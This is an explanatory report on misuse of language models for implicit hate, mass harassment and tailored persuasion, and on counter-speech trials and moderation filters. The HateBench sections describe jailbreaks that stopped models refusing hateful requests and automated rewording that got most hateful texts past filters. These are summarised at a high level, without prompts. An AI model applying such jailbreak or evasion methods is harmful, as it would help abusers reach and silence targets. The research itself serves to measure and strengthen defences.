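# Misuse of generative models for evasive abuse, coordinated harassment and persuasive manipulation online

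## What kinds of abuse are at issue, and how do platforms police them?

A language model is trained on large amounts of text and writes new text in response to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft replies to hate speech, among many other things, but the same models can also write abuse and propaganda. This misuse takes three main forms.

Three kinds of abuse are at issue. The first is abuse worded so that automatic filters miss it. For example, under a news story about a refugee family, someone might post a courteous paragraph about house prices whose only real point is that the family does not belong in the town. The second is a campaign against one person by many accounts. After a town councillor votes to close a swimming pool, three hundred accounts might ask her by the next morning when she will resign, all politely and in different words.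 The third is persuasive messages tailored to each reader. A group that opposes a new bus lane might hide its identity and write to a shopkeeper about lost deliveries and to a parent about the school crossing.

The paragraph about house prices is implicit hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or ethnicity, through hints, framing or argument, without slurs or threats. Implicit hate is more common than the open kind, as Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues report in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of researchers and practitioners. It is also harder for both people and software to recognise, since a neighbour with an honest worry about house prices could write almost the same paragraph.

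### Why abuse and counter-speech draw on one ability

Counter-speech is a direct reply to hate speech that tries to undermine it or support its target. A volunteer who wants to answer the paragraph about house prices has to work out what it implies, since the writer never states it. She also has to guess what kind of person the writer is, because an anxious neighbour will respond to different things than someone performing for friends. Then she has to pick a tone. Obermaier and colleagues sort the options into appeals to empathy, reasons and facts, reminders of the norms of the discussion, sanctions such as mockery, and messages of support for the target. In one German study that they cite, only 25% of the people who saw hate speech online stepped in, and regular counter-speakers often name the time it takes to write a convincing reply as an obstacle. A language model removes most of that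 work, so researchers have tried using one, with mixed results in field trials.

Models have trouble interpreting online hate because much of it consists of a single short sentence with the hostility left implicit, and models generally do better with more context, according to *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024). Its remedy is to train the model on detailed instructions that direct it to the post's context and implied meaning.

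An attacker also needs to read the post, guess what its author cares about, and choose a tone, but has a different aim. In research on counter-speech, developers choose the aim explicitly. Hong and Blanco (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, steered models towards two outcomes. In one, the conversation that follows stays fairly civil; in the other, the hateful commenter returns to the thread without posting more hate. They tried written instructions, further training on examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well on the chosen measure. The replies moved in the intended direction, though their quality and style varied between models. Both outcomes were benign, but it is fairly safe to infer from how the method works that nothing in the general approach limits developers to benign outcomes.

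The wording also doesn't reliably separate support from attack. Obermaier and colleagues count sarcasm and plain insults as a recognised, though less effective, form of counter-speech. They also warn that people could use generative models to mass-produce hate speech against those who speak up.

Companies that make language models try to separate harmful uses from acceptable ones by training the models to refuse requests they judge harmful. A model has to base that judgement on whatever the request reveals about its purpose. Refusal also offers less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they are used.

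### What gets cheaper and what does not

Most obviously, generative models reduce the work of writing. Their ability to vary the text matters as much for the councillor's three hundred messages, since identical copies would be easy to spot. Models can also translate, so a propagandist no longer needs to be fluent in English or any other language, as Dhamani and Engler pointed out in *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier* (2023). They also expected models to make it easier to tailor a message to what is known about its reader. The bus-lane group can write a separate letter for every household.

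In one experiment, a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories through long personal exchanges. Obermaier and colleagues note that human volunteers could never find the time to do this at scale. Someone who wants to wear a target down is also short of time, and could use a chatbot in the same way. An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as posting and replying, over many steps. It could do some of the work of running an operation as well as the writing. A set of such agents with lasting identities and a shared aim is called an AI swarm.

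None of this supplies accounts, followers, reach or a motive. Creating and selling accounts has become a business of its own. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they looked old enough to use. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists that case under fraud, but covert political campaigns buy from similar suppliers. One network, run from France and Spain, targeted audiences in France and several African countries. It appears to have got some of its fake profiles from account farms, which are businesses that create accounts in bulk, and it also spent around $21,400 on advertisements.

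That network was an influence operation, a campaign to shift opinion or silence critics while hiding who is behind it. Meta still regards platform defences as the main limit on such campaigns, even though generated content has become nearly standard in them. This judgement deserves some caution because Meta is assessing its own defences and can count only the networks it found.

The missing ingredients also matter less for some misuses than for others. An influence operation fails if nobody sees it, but a harasser only has to reach the target. The councillor's inbox is already open, so a few hundred accounts with no followers may be enough for harassment.

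### Filters, reviewers and reports

Platforms rely first on a moderation filter, software that scores posts for abuse and flags or removes those above a threshold. The simplest filters look for words on a list. They are easy to understand but ignore context, so they can flag a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. Most current filters learn from examples. People label thousands of posts as hateful or acceptable, a model learns which features go with which label, and the developers test it on labelled posts held out of training. Dhamani and Engler note that the same ability makes language models good at both writing and classifying posts, and that they may need only a handful of examples where an older filter needed thousands.

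*How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that at Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers first see posts that could lead to offline harm and violating posts that are spreading fast, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. The company has more than 15,000 reviewers. It is now moving more of the work to newer AI systems, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still make the final decision on some matters, including appeals against disabled accounts.

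User reports catch some of the abuse that automated filters miss. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that, for most categories, over 90% of the content Meta acts on is found by its technology before anyone reports it. This figure excludes abuse that neither the software nor users caught, so it doesn't show how much gets through.

Three measures make the performance of a filter easier to discuss, and they apply equally to tools that look for false accounts:

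- Recall is the share of abusive posts (or false accounts) that a detector catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts (or genuine accounts) that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that it rightly flagged.

When abuse is rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can flag more acceptable posts than abusive ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive, and a filter flags 80 of those and 99 of the 9,900 acceptable posts, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. But only 80 of the 179 flagged posts are abusive, so its precision is about 45%.

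Abusive posts tend to score higher than acceptable ones, but the two ranges overlap, so lowering the threshold to catch more abusive posts also catches more acceptable ones.

Meta, by contrast, has recently scaled back its automated enforcement. It estimated that in December 2024 one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding those made against large spam attacks. It then raised thresholds, switched off some automated systems and began to wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of most violations changed little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose, however, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of content. Meta attributes this to a burst of sharing in March, but the increase is so small that it is hard to tell whether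 the higher thresholds contributed.

By the middle of 2026, the precision of Meta's removals averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Those averages cover everything Meta removes, from nudity to terrorism, so precision for implicit hate could be much lower. Filters learn from labels on which several people agreed, and Obermaier and colleagues point out that this can teach a system to focus on some styles of hate speech and miss subtler ones. Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Studies that Obermaier and colleagues cite found that classifiers mark the speech of Black Americans as offensive more often than that of white Americans.

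### When no single message breaks a rule

Harassment is repeated or coordinated hostile contact aimed at a particular person. It can overlap with hate speech, as when a stranger keeps sending someone racist messages, but either can occur without the other. *Adult cyber abuse and online hate*, from the Australian regulator eSafety, explains that the agency can act on serious abuse of a specific adult, but this power does not cover, for example, a derogatory claim about all trans people. Repetition matters in the law of England and Wales, where the Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalking or Harassment* tells prosecutors that a "course of conduct" must comprise two or more occasions.

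A filter that reads one post at a time can miss this kind of abuse. Each of the three hundred messages to the councillor is a fair question to an elected official, so a filter that passes them all has made no error by its own standard, even though three hundred strangers have demanded her resignation overnight. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) describes a workshop in which a moderator made a similar point, that messages which are not hateful individually do far more harm when enough people send them. The scholar Alice Marwick calls this networked harassment, in which many people connected by social media harass one individual. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) applies the term to floods of abuse on the live-streaming site Twitch.

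*The Chilling* (2025), a study of attacks on journalists, observes that much moderation research focuses on how to handle a single toxic post, and calls for tools that deal with coordinated groups. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), a study of attacks that combine human users with automated accounts, finds that there are too many attackers to reason with one by one, and that the messages arrive too fast for moderators or software to handle.

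Platform rules now partly address coordinated harassment. In October 2021, Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) announced that the company would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as government dissidents, even when the content on its own broke no rule. Such a policy is difficult to enforce. Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), a policy discussion, acknowledged that the company had no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading, its word for a group's organised attack on a target.

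The current rules would probably not help the councillor much. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* lists people at heightened risk, including human rights defenders, election officials and minors, but an ordinary local politician is not obviously covered. For everyone else, unless a state-linked network is behind the harassment, protection against mass harassment depends largely on whether the content is itself abusive or objectionable. Meta also leaves some kinds of bullying up until the target, or someone acting for her, confirms that they are unwelcome.

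Someone targeted by three hundred politely worded accounts would have a better chance of getting them removed if one person ran them all. That would be coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which many accounts act together while misrepresenting who runs them. Meta removes such networks for the deception, whatever they post, so polite wording would not protect them. It finds them through behavioural signals, technical traces and links between accounts. Three hundred real people who had agreed on a plan in a group chat would not break this rule, because they are who they claim to be.

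In November 2025 guidance on the abuse of women, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, suggested that platforms consider responding to pile-ons of either kind with limits on how fast people can post, a quick way to block or mute many accounts at once, and better tools for filing several reports together. These measures don't require platforms to judge the wording of any one message.

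## Does counter-speech written by a model reduce hate?

Counter-speech can affect the author of a hateful post, the people the post attacks, and bystanders who read it. Two field trials have tested model-written replies to real hateful posts. In one, bystanders liked the posts somewhat less. In the other, there was little sign that authors behaved better and some hints that they behaved worse. Neither trial measured how the targets felt.

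### Fewer likes in Poland

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, searched X (formerly Twitter) for four weeks in 2023 for Polish posts attacking Ukrainian refugees. They randomly assigned half of the posts to get no reply. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted a short reply, often citing one of 23 articles that the researchers had vetted, and an account openly labelled as a bot posted it. Each reply cost about five cents to generate. People checked all 1,282 drafts and rejected 406, including 238 because the detection software had mistaken an acceptable post for hate. In the end, 753 posts had a reply and 729 did not.

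The researchers measured how many likes per view each post gained from shortly after they detected it until six days after the trial's last reply. Among posts that started a thread and gained at least ten views, those with a reply averaged 2.7 likes per 100 views, 23% fewer than the 3.5 averaged by those without a reply.

This result is fragile. Among thread-starting posts that gained at least 100 views, the fall was only 8%, which could easily be chance. When the hateful post was itself a reply, there was no clear effect. Only one of the four comparisons showed a significant fall, with a p-value of 0.027, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. The average also gives a post with ten views as much weight as one with thousands, so a few likes on rarely seen posts can move it. The groups may not be perfectly matched either, because reviewers dropped some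 posts from the treated group when the draft reply was poor, and the control group had no drafts to judge.

The model-written replies also prompted more discussion, raising other users' replies per view by 158% on thread-starting posts with at least ten views. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of these came from the original author or people already following the topic. They did not check whether the new replies were hateful or supportive, which matters more to a refugee reading the thread than the likes do.

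### Little change among hateful authors

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on X, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. They randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted something hateful to one of five groups. Two groups got a generic message that people had written beforehand, and two got a reply that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, had written for the specific post. Within each pair, one group's replies appealed to empathy for the people attacked, while the other's warned of consequences, such as damage to the poster's reputation. The control group got no reply. For the next two weeks, the researchers used software to count hateful posts and score toxicity in all five groups.

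| Reply | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Model-written empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Model-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between users, such as how much hate they had posted before, Bär and colleagues found that generic warnings led to 1.03 fewer hateful posts per user than no reply (p = 0.022), a drop of about 11%. Neither kind of model-written reply produced a statistically clear reduction. But users who got model-written empathy posted on average 0.89 fewer hateful posts than the control group, nearly as large a drop, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

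The case for a backfire is weaker than the title suggests. It rests on three comparisons:

- Authors who got model-written empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than those who got no reply. Generic empathy had almost the same effect (2.6 points, p = 0.055), so the appeal to empathy may have been the problem, whoever wrote it.
- Model-written warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than generic warnings. This difference stopped being significant once the analysis let effects differ between paying subscribers and other users.
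- Toxicity rose by 2.8 points more after model-written empathy than after generic empathy (p = 0.048). Compared with no reply, though, none of the four kinds of reply changed toxicity significantly.

The researchers made eighteen such comparisons in their main analysis. If no reply had any effect, about one of the eighteen would have a p-value below the 0.05 threshold by chance. Four were below that threshold, none by a wide margin. The same caution applies to the benefit of generic warnings.

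Bär and colleagues suggest that the people who posted hate may have recognised the replies as machine-written and felt deceived, since the accounts posed as ordinary people. Obermaier and colleagues describe this as a finding of the trial, but nobody asked the posters what they thought. The design also cannot separate the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of tailoring it to the post, because people wrote all the generic replies and a model wrote all the tailored ones.

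Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Obermaier and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a bot replied to personal attacks on two Reddit forums with disapproval, reminders of norms or appeals to empathy, and the share of verbal aggression fell. Generic messages also reduced hate on Twitter in several field experiments. Bär and colleagues think the platform, now called X, may since have become so hostile that people who post hate fear fewer repercussions.

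### Why both results can hold

A reply can change what onlookers do without changing what the author does. Someone scrolling past the paragraph about house prices only has to read the reply beneath it and decide not to press "like". One short reply from a stranger gives the author little reason to back down in public or quietly drop a habit.

The trials also had different baselines. Podolak and colleagues compared a generated reply with no reply, so a stock sentence might have reduced likes just as much. On X, the model's worst results came mostly from comparisons with generic messages. The Polish bot also disclosed that it was a bot and relied heavily on facts, whereas the accounts on X passed as human and appealed to feelings or issued warnings. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

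The evidence here covers little subtle hate. The trial on X collected posts by searching for slurs, group names and a few other words, so it would probably have missed a polite paragraph about "the family at number 12".

### What bystanders and raters thought of the replies

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replies from a chatbot might also move bystanders to speak up. The chatbot, Civilbot, used OpenAI's GPT-5. On a mock version of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, 52 people aged 18 to 27 each read eight hateful posts, followed by replies that varied in tone, in whether they asked a question, and in whether they appealed to reason or emotion. Participants generally found Civilbot credible and took its replies as a sign that the community rejected hate, but they also found its reasoning shallow or "too AI-like". Appeals to reason tended to work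 better than appeals to emotion.

Civilbot's replies had a small effect on participants' willingness to act, and it went both ways. Good replies encouraged some people to join in, but others felt that the bot had dealt with the matter. Poor replies put some people off and annoyed others into wanting to do better themselves. Wang and colleagues had recruited people who already opposed hate but usually kept quiet, so their study can't show whether Civilbot would sway undecided people. The study also relied on what participants reported right after reading, and people who say they would speak up may not do so.

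Other studies have had many more people rate generated replies. In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2, an older Meta model, answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some versions were given only the comment, while others were also given the preceding conversation, the author's earlier comments, or both. Some were trained further on counter-speech or Reddit exchanges. Almost 4,800 online workers then rated a selection of the replies, about half of them with background on the conversation and the author.

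Raters without that background thought the version given both the conversation and the author's history, but no further training, produced more suitable replies than the basic version. They also thought its replies were more likely to persuade the author to return in a civil manner. Raters with the background did not rate it significantly more persuasive than the basic version, though they did favour a version given only the conversation.

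The workers rated six versions with extra context or training, and four did worse than the basic one. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this to the further training. In the worst case, 91% of replies made no recognisable attempt to moderate the person they were answering, and 9% were toxic. The model without further training never failed in either way when given the same background on that person, so the background did not by itself cause these failures.

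These ratings don't necessarily contradict the trial on X, because the two studies used the word "generic" differently. Cima and colleagues called a reply generic if a model wrote it after reading only the toxic comment, which is close to what Bär and colleagues called a contextualised reply. Bär and colleagues' generic messages were stock sentences, which the Reddit study did not include. Their model received no information about the author beyond the post, so the X trial didn't test replies tailored to the person. The Reddit study didn't test whether any reply changed an author's behaviour. Its raters were guessing how someone else would react, and they often disagreed with one another.

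### Where a model can help someone who wants to reply

A model can help with counter-speech without posting anything itself. Obermaier and colleagues divide counter-speech into four phases: detecting the hate, deciding whether to act, writing the reply and handling the aftermath. They see a use for models in all four, but this is largely expert judgement because only a handful of studies have tested how real users respond.

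A volunteer who sees the paragraph about house prices could ask a model to explain what the paragraph implies. Obermaier and colleagues expect such tools to be especially useful to people who are unsure of themselves or new to counter-speech. But publicly flagging a post can draw more attention to it, and an authoritarian government could use similar detection software to find dissidents.

Even after the volunteer has understood the post, she may assume that someone else will answer it. Software could show her how far the post has spread, or examples of replies that made a difference. However, the people most likely to install such a tool already want to step in, and a pushy prompt may irritate them.

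Models save the most time in drafting, but this is also where a writer might paste in a suggestion without thinking about it. According to research cited in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024), people hesitate to use fully generated counter-speech because it strips away their voice. Readers also rate generated text as less empathetic, and large amounts of it could crowd out real conversation. Obermaier and colleagues therefore recommend that models help with logic, contradictions and de-escalation while people supply empathy and solidarity. The Civilbot results fit this recommendation fairly well, and the trial on X gives it mixed support. Toxicity rose less after empathetic counter-speech written by people than after empathetic counter-speech written by a model, but deletions and later hateful posts did not differ significantly.

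A volunteer who posts counter-speech may become a target herself. A model could hide abusive comments from her, help her answer calmly, or keep a record that she can use in a complaint. But her opponents might also flood her with generated abuse or use the platform's own tools to mass-report her account. Either could make her less willing to speak up again.

For people under attack, the most relevant counter-speech may be a message of support. Research cited by Obermaier and colleagues suggests such messages can lessen the harm, although a target may also find them shallow. It is unclear whether support from a model would have the same effect, particularly if the target knew no person was behind it.

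### Does weak counter-speech imply weak abuse?

In the trial on X, replies that a model wrote for individual hateful posts did not sway the people who had posted them. That doesn't necessarily mean that abuse a model writes for a particular victim would do little harm.

This doesn't follow, because counter-speech aimed at someone who has just posted hate works only if that person decides to stop, or at least to delete the post, while abuse can work without changing the victim's mind about anything. The councillor who voted to close the swimming pool may still think she was right, but dread opening her inbox or decide not to stand again. Obermaier and colleagues list reduced well-being and silencing among the effects of hate speech, and note that bystanders also withdraw from debates for fear of becoming targets.

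A model-written reply that makes its reader angrier has failed as counter-speech, but a harasser may want that effect. Sounding like a machine may also matter less for abuse. An appeal to empathy loses much of its force when nobody seems to be behind it, but a message that mentions where the victim's children go to school could be frightening even if it sounds machine-written.

The trial has some bearing on abuse that depends on persuasion, such as a single short message meant to turn the councillor's supporters against her. But people who post hate on X are an unusually resistant audience, and her supporters might be easier to persuade. The trial provides no evidence on whether tailoring strengthens or weakens abuse meant to hurt or silence someone. Testing that directly would mean sending people abuse to see how badly it affected them, which no ethics board should approve.

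## Do moderation filters catch abuse written by a model?

Tests suggest that moderation filters catch most openly hateful text written by a language model, even though most filters were trained on abuse written by people, which reads a little differently. They miss much of the model's hateful text once someone alters the wording to evade them, and they miss most hostility phrased as a polite argument.

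### Openly hateful text

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 groups of people, including refugees, Christians and people with hearing impairments. The researchers used six short requests, three for something hostile and three for something neutral or favourable. They sent each request to every model three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to stop a model from refusing. They labelled the 11,016 responses by hand and set aside 3,178 refusals. They then tested eight filters on the remaining 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 acceptable ones.

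The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. TweetHate, a free filter trained on tweets, had the highest score at 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852, Google's Perspective 0.821 and the weakest filter 0.730. OpenAI's service caught more of the hateful texts than TweetHate did, 90% compared with 81%.

All eight filters did worse on posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, where TweetHate scored 0.742 and OpenAI's filter 0.632. So hate speech does not become hard to catch just because a model wrote it. However, these blunt requests probably produced blunt answers, and someone trying to avoid a filter would ask for something subtler.

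The published precision and recall imply that OpenAI's filter also flagged about 19% of the acceptable texts, and TweetHate about 8%. Those rates would be far too high on a platform where nearly all posts are acceptable, but the acceptable texts in this test were unusual. Many came from jailbroken models, which sometimes swear even when complimenting someone.

Swearing also helps to explain why most of the filters scored much lower on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 to 0.621, and Shen and colleagues concluded that filters lose effectiveness on newer models. But 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective judged 46% of GPT-4's acceptable texts correctly, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's. Much of the fall therefore came from false alarms rather than missed hate speech.

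Perspective's scores on generated text also varied by target, from 0.933 for Christians down to 0.667 for gay people. On posts written by people, it scored 0.804 for gay people, so a filter's scores on human-written posts may poorly predict how well it protects a group from generated ones.

### What the models were willing to write

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same six models and three newer ones, collecting 16,524 responses. The table shows how many of each model's 1,836 responses were hateful.

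| Model | Original test | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |

Only one of the two jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. This is real progress, but the replication reused old requests and jailbreaks, which OpenAI had had time to block. The results can't show that these models would refuse a newer jailbreak or a request that hid its purpose. They also provide little evidence of how often refusals hold up in live use.

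Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model, declined only six times. Of its responses, 1,253 were labelled hateful, but only 918 answered a request for something hostile, so at least 335 of the hateful ones answered a neutral or favourable request. The jailbreaks may have made the model offensive whatever the request, though some of the labels may also be wrong. GPT-OSS, which is also open-weight, produced nothing hateful, so a downloadable model won't necessarily comply, but someone who wants hateful text needs only one model that will.

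In the replication, Becker and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5-mini, for nearly all the labelling. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of the original texts and 88% of a sample of 900 new ones. When the labels differed, GPT-5-mini had usually marked acceptable text as hateful. The counts can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers ran the same versions of four older open-weight models as before, yet the count for one of them, OPT, more than doubled. They could not fully explain this, but GPT-5-mini's labels differed from human labels on 36% of the OPT texts in the sample. The falls for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more trustworthy, because GPT-5-mini's tendency to label text as hateful would have hidden some of the improvement.

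The choice of labeller may also have favoured OpenAI's newer moderation filter. It had the highest F1 score on the new texts, 0.891, and Becker and colleagues suspect this is partly because OpenAI also made the labelling model. On the original texts, which people had labelled, the filter scored 0.838, level with OpenAI's older filter and just behind TweetHate.

### Text altered to get past a filter

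In the tests described so far, nobody had tried to evade the filters. Shen and colleagues also took 120 hateful texts that all three tested filters were supposed to have flagged, and altered them automatically in several ways. Every method got more than 70% of the texts past each filter.

Becker and colleagues noticed that six of the original 120 texts had been below the threshold for OpenAI's filter before anyone altered them. When they replicated the test on a fresh sample, the result held, but success rates fell by about six percentage points on average. Success rates were roughly five points lower against OpenAI's newer filter than against its predecessor, but even the least effective method still got about two-thirds of the fresh sample past the newer filter.

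A high success rate can overstate how much abuse would reach its target. Some alterations changed which group a text attacked or removed the hostility, and a filter is right to pass a text that is no longer hateful. Becker and colleagues checked small samples by hand and found that 70–100% of the altered texts were as hateful as before, except with one method that did worse. The tests also let the attacker try each version on the real filter, often more than a hundred times per text. Without that feedback, success rates were mostly between 20% and 60%, which would still be a serious weakness for a platform that relied on its filter alone.

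### Why hints are harder to catch than slurs

A filter can easily learn to recognise a slur because the hostility is in a single word. Shen and colleagues measured which words most influenced three of the filters, and the top words for each were mostly names of groups and demeaning words such as "inferior". The paragraph about house prices contains neither kind of word. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports similar trouble with irony, euphemism, coded language and remarks that make sense only to people with the right background knowledge.

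Language models' ability to write subtle hate in bulk can help people build filters as well as evade them. Before ChatGPT was released, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) argued in *ToxiGen* that filters relied too heavily on mentions of minority groups, partly because such mentions often appear in hateful posts in the training data. As a result, filters flagged harmless sentences about those groups and missed subtle attacks on them. The researchers had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, about half of them harmful and the rest benign. Some 98% contained no slurs or swearing. Further training on these statements improved existing filters by 7–19% on three collections of posts written mostly by people.

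The problem persists. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used a language model to turn each of 4,745 hateful posts about 28 groups into a calm argument for the same conclusion. They then made two vaguer versions of each argument, one that only hinted at the group and another that also disguised the hostility. The table shows the percentage that twelve filters caught.

| Type of filter | Original post | Calm argument | Group only hinted at | Hostility veiled too |
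|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Models built for safety checks (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| General open-weight models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Proprietary models (2) | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The way the researchers chose the posts and arguments probably exaggerates the drop. They kept only original posts that most of a panel of eleven filters had flagged, and several of those filters were also in the test, so the posts were unusually easy to catch. They then discarded arguments that two other filters flagged, which may have left arguments that were unusually hard to catch.

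People didn't always see the hostility either. In a sample of 500 sets, annotators confirmed it in 85% of the calm arguments but only 64% of the most veiled versions. But ambiguity can't explain the whole gap. If the sample is typical, the filters caught at most a third of the veiled posts that people recognised as hostile, even if people recognised the hostility in every veiled post the filters flagged.

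Hostility about politics and social class was the hardest to catch, probably because it looks so much like ordinary debate. For example, a demand to keep a group out of a town can resemble a planning objection, which platforms have good reason to allow.

### Do filters built on language models close the gap?

Moderation filters catch some of this abuse, but not all of it. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the original posts, 70% of the calm arguments and about half of the posts in each vaguer version, while one of the older classifiers caught none of the arguments. But this test included no acceptable posts, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

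Su and colleagues ran a smaller test that paired hostile arguments with similar ones that reached a friendly conclusion. GPT-5-mini classified 73% correctly and GPT-OSS 55%, where guessing would get about 50%. Human annotators agreed with the intended label for 86% of a balanced sample. Both models had scored above 90% on HateCheck, an older set of short, mostly explicit test sentences.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues spelled out the unstated premise for the model, such as the claim that a group harms the community. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, then caught 92% of the most veiled posts, up from 23%. They conclude that models can recognise hostility but fail to work out the missing steps. This is plausible, but the added premise is often openly hostile, so the model may have reacted to the premise alone. A real filter would also have to infer the premise itself, and might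 wrongly infer it from a sincere worry about house prices.

Giving the model more context could help. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) had an AI moderator consult other agents that represented particular communities. This was more accurate and fairer than standard ways of prompting a single model. They tested it on the statements from *ToxiGen*, so it might do less well on real posts.

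Performance also depends on the language. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote short test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, which native speakers checked. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. The weakest model scored only 0.54 in Tagalog. Most models handled threats and slurs well, had mixed results on implied insults, and struggled with local slang. Further training on social media posts often helped, but it made some models worse in Indonesian, Malay and Mandarin.

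Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on real posts in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, mostly in samples across eight languages. None of the older filters they tried had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a much newer language model, caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others. Its advantage on curated tests did not carry over to ordinary posts.

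### Whose acceptable posts get flagged

Some false alarms affect the people filters are meant to protect. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, which other companies use to screen posts. All five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. The services often treated the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate, the fault Hartvigsen and colleagues had described three years earlier.

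The same group can therefore suffer from both kinds of error. A filter may leave up a veiled attack on a gay man but remove his own post about being gay. In the replication of the 2025 test, Perspective wrongly flagged nearly six acceptable texts about gay people for every hateful one it caught. One of the wrongly flagged texts said that gay people are awesome. Becker and colleagues attribute this problem to the thresholds they had chosen, because it disappeared when they used the original results. A platform that picks its threshold by overall accuracy could make the same mistake without noticing, because overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy for one group is low.

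Filters can also wrongly flag counter-speech, because it may repeat the hateful words it condemns. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services over-flagged such replies, and Ng and colleagues found that they were among the hardest cases for the language models they tested. Stricter filtering could therefore silence some of the people who answer hate speech and still miss the paragraph about house prices.

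### What a small error rate does to a large platform

Suppose 1% of a million posts are abusive. A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate catches 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive posts, but it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. Only 31% of its 28,800 flags are correct.

Now suppose that abusers use a language model to reword their posts, and recall falls to 50%. The number of abusive posts that get through rises from 1,000 to 5,000. The filter still flags 19,800 acceptable posts, so only 20% of its flags are right.

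The platform could lower the filter's threshold to catch more of the reworded posts. If that brought recall back to 90% but raised the false-positive rate to 6%, the filter would flag 59,400 acceptable posts, and only 13% of all flagged posts would be abusive. Rewording can thus harm people who never see the abuse, since the platform may remove their posts by mistake.

These figures are invented, but the real share of hate speech may be even lower. Tonneau and colleagues found that an average of only 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages. At that rate, only about 12% of the tweets flagged by even the filter with 90% recall would be hateful. Many of the false alarms in their study were rude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group. Such tweets are far more common on a real platform than in most test sets.

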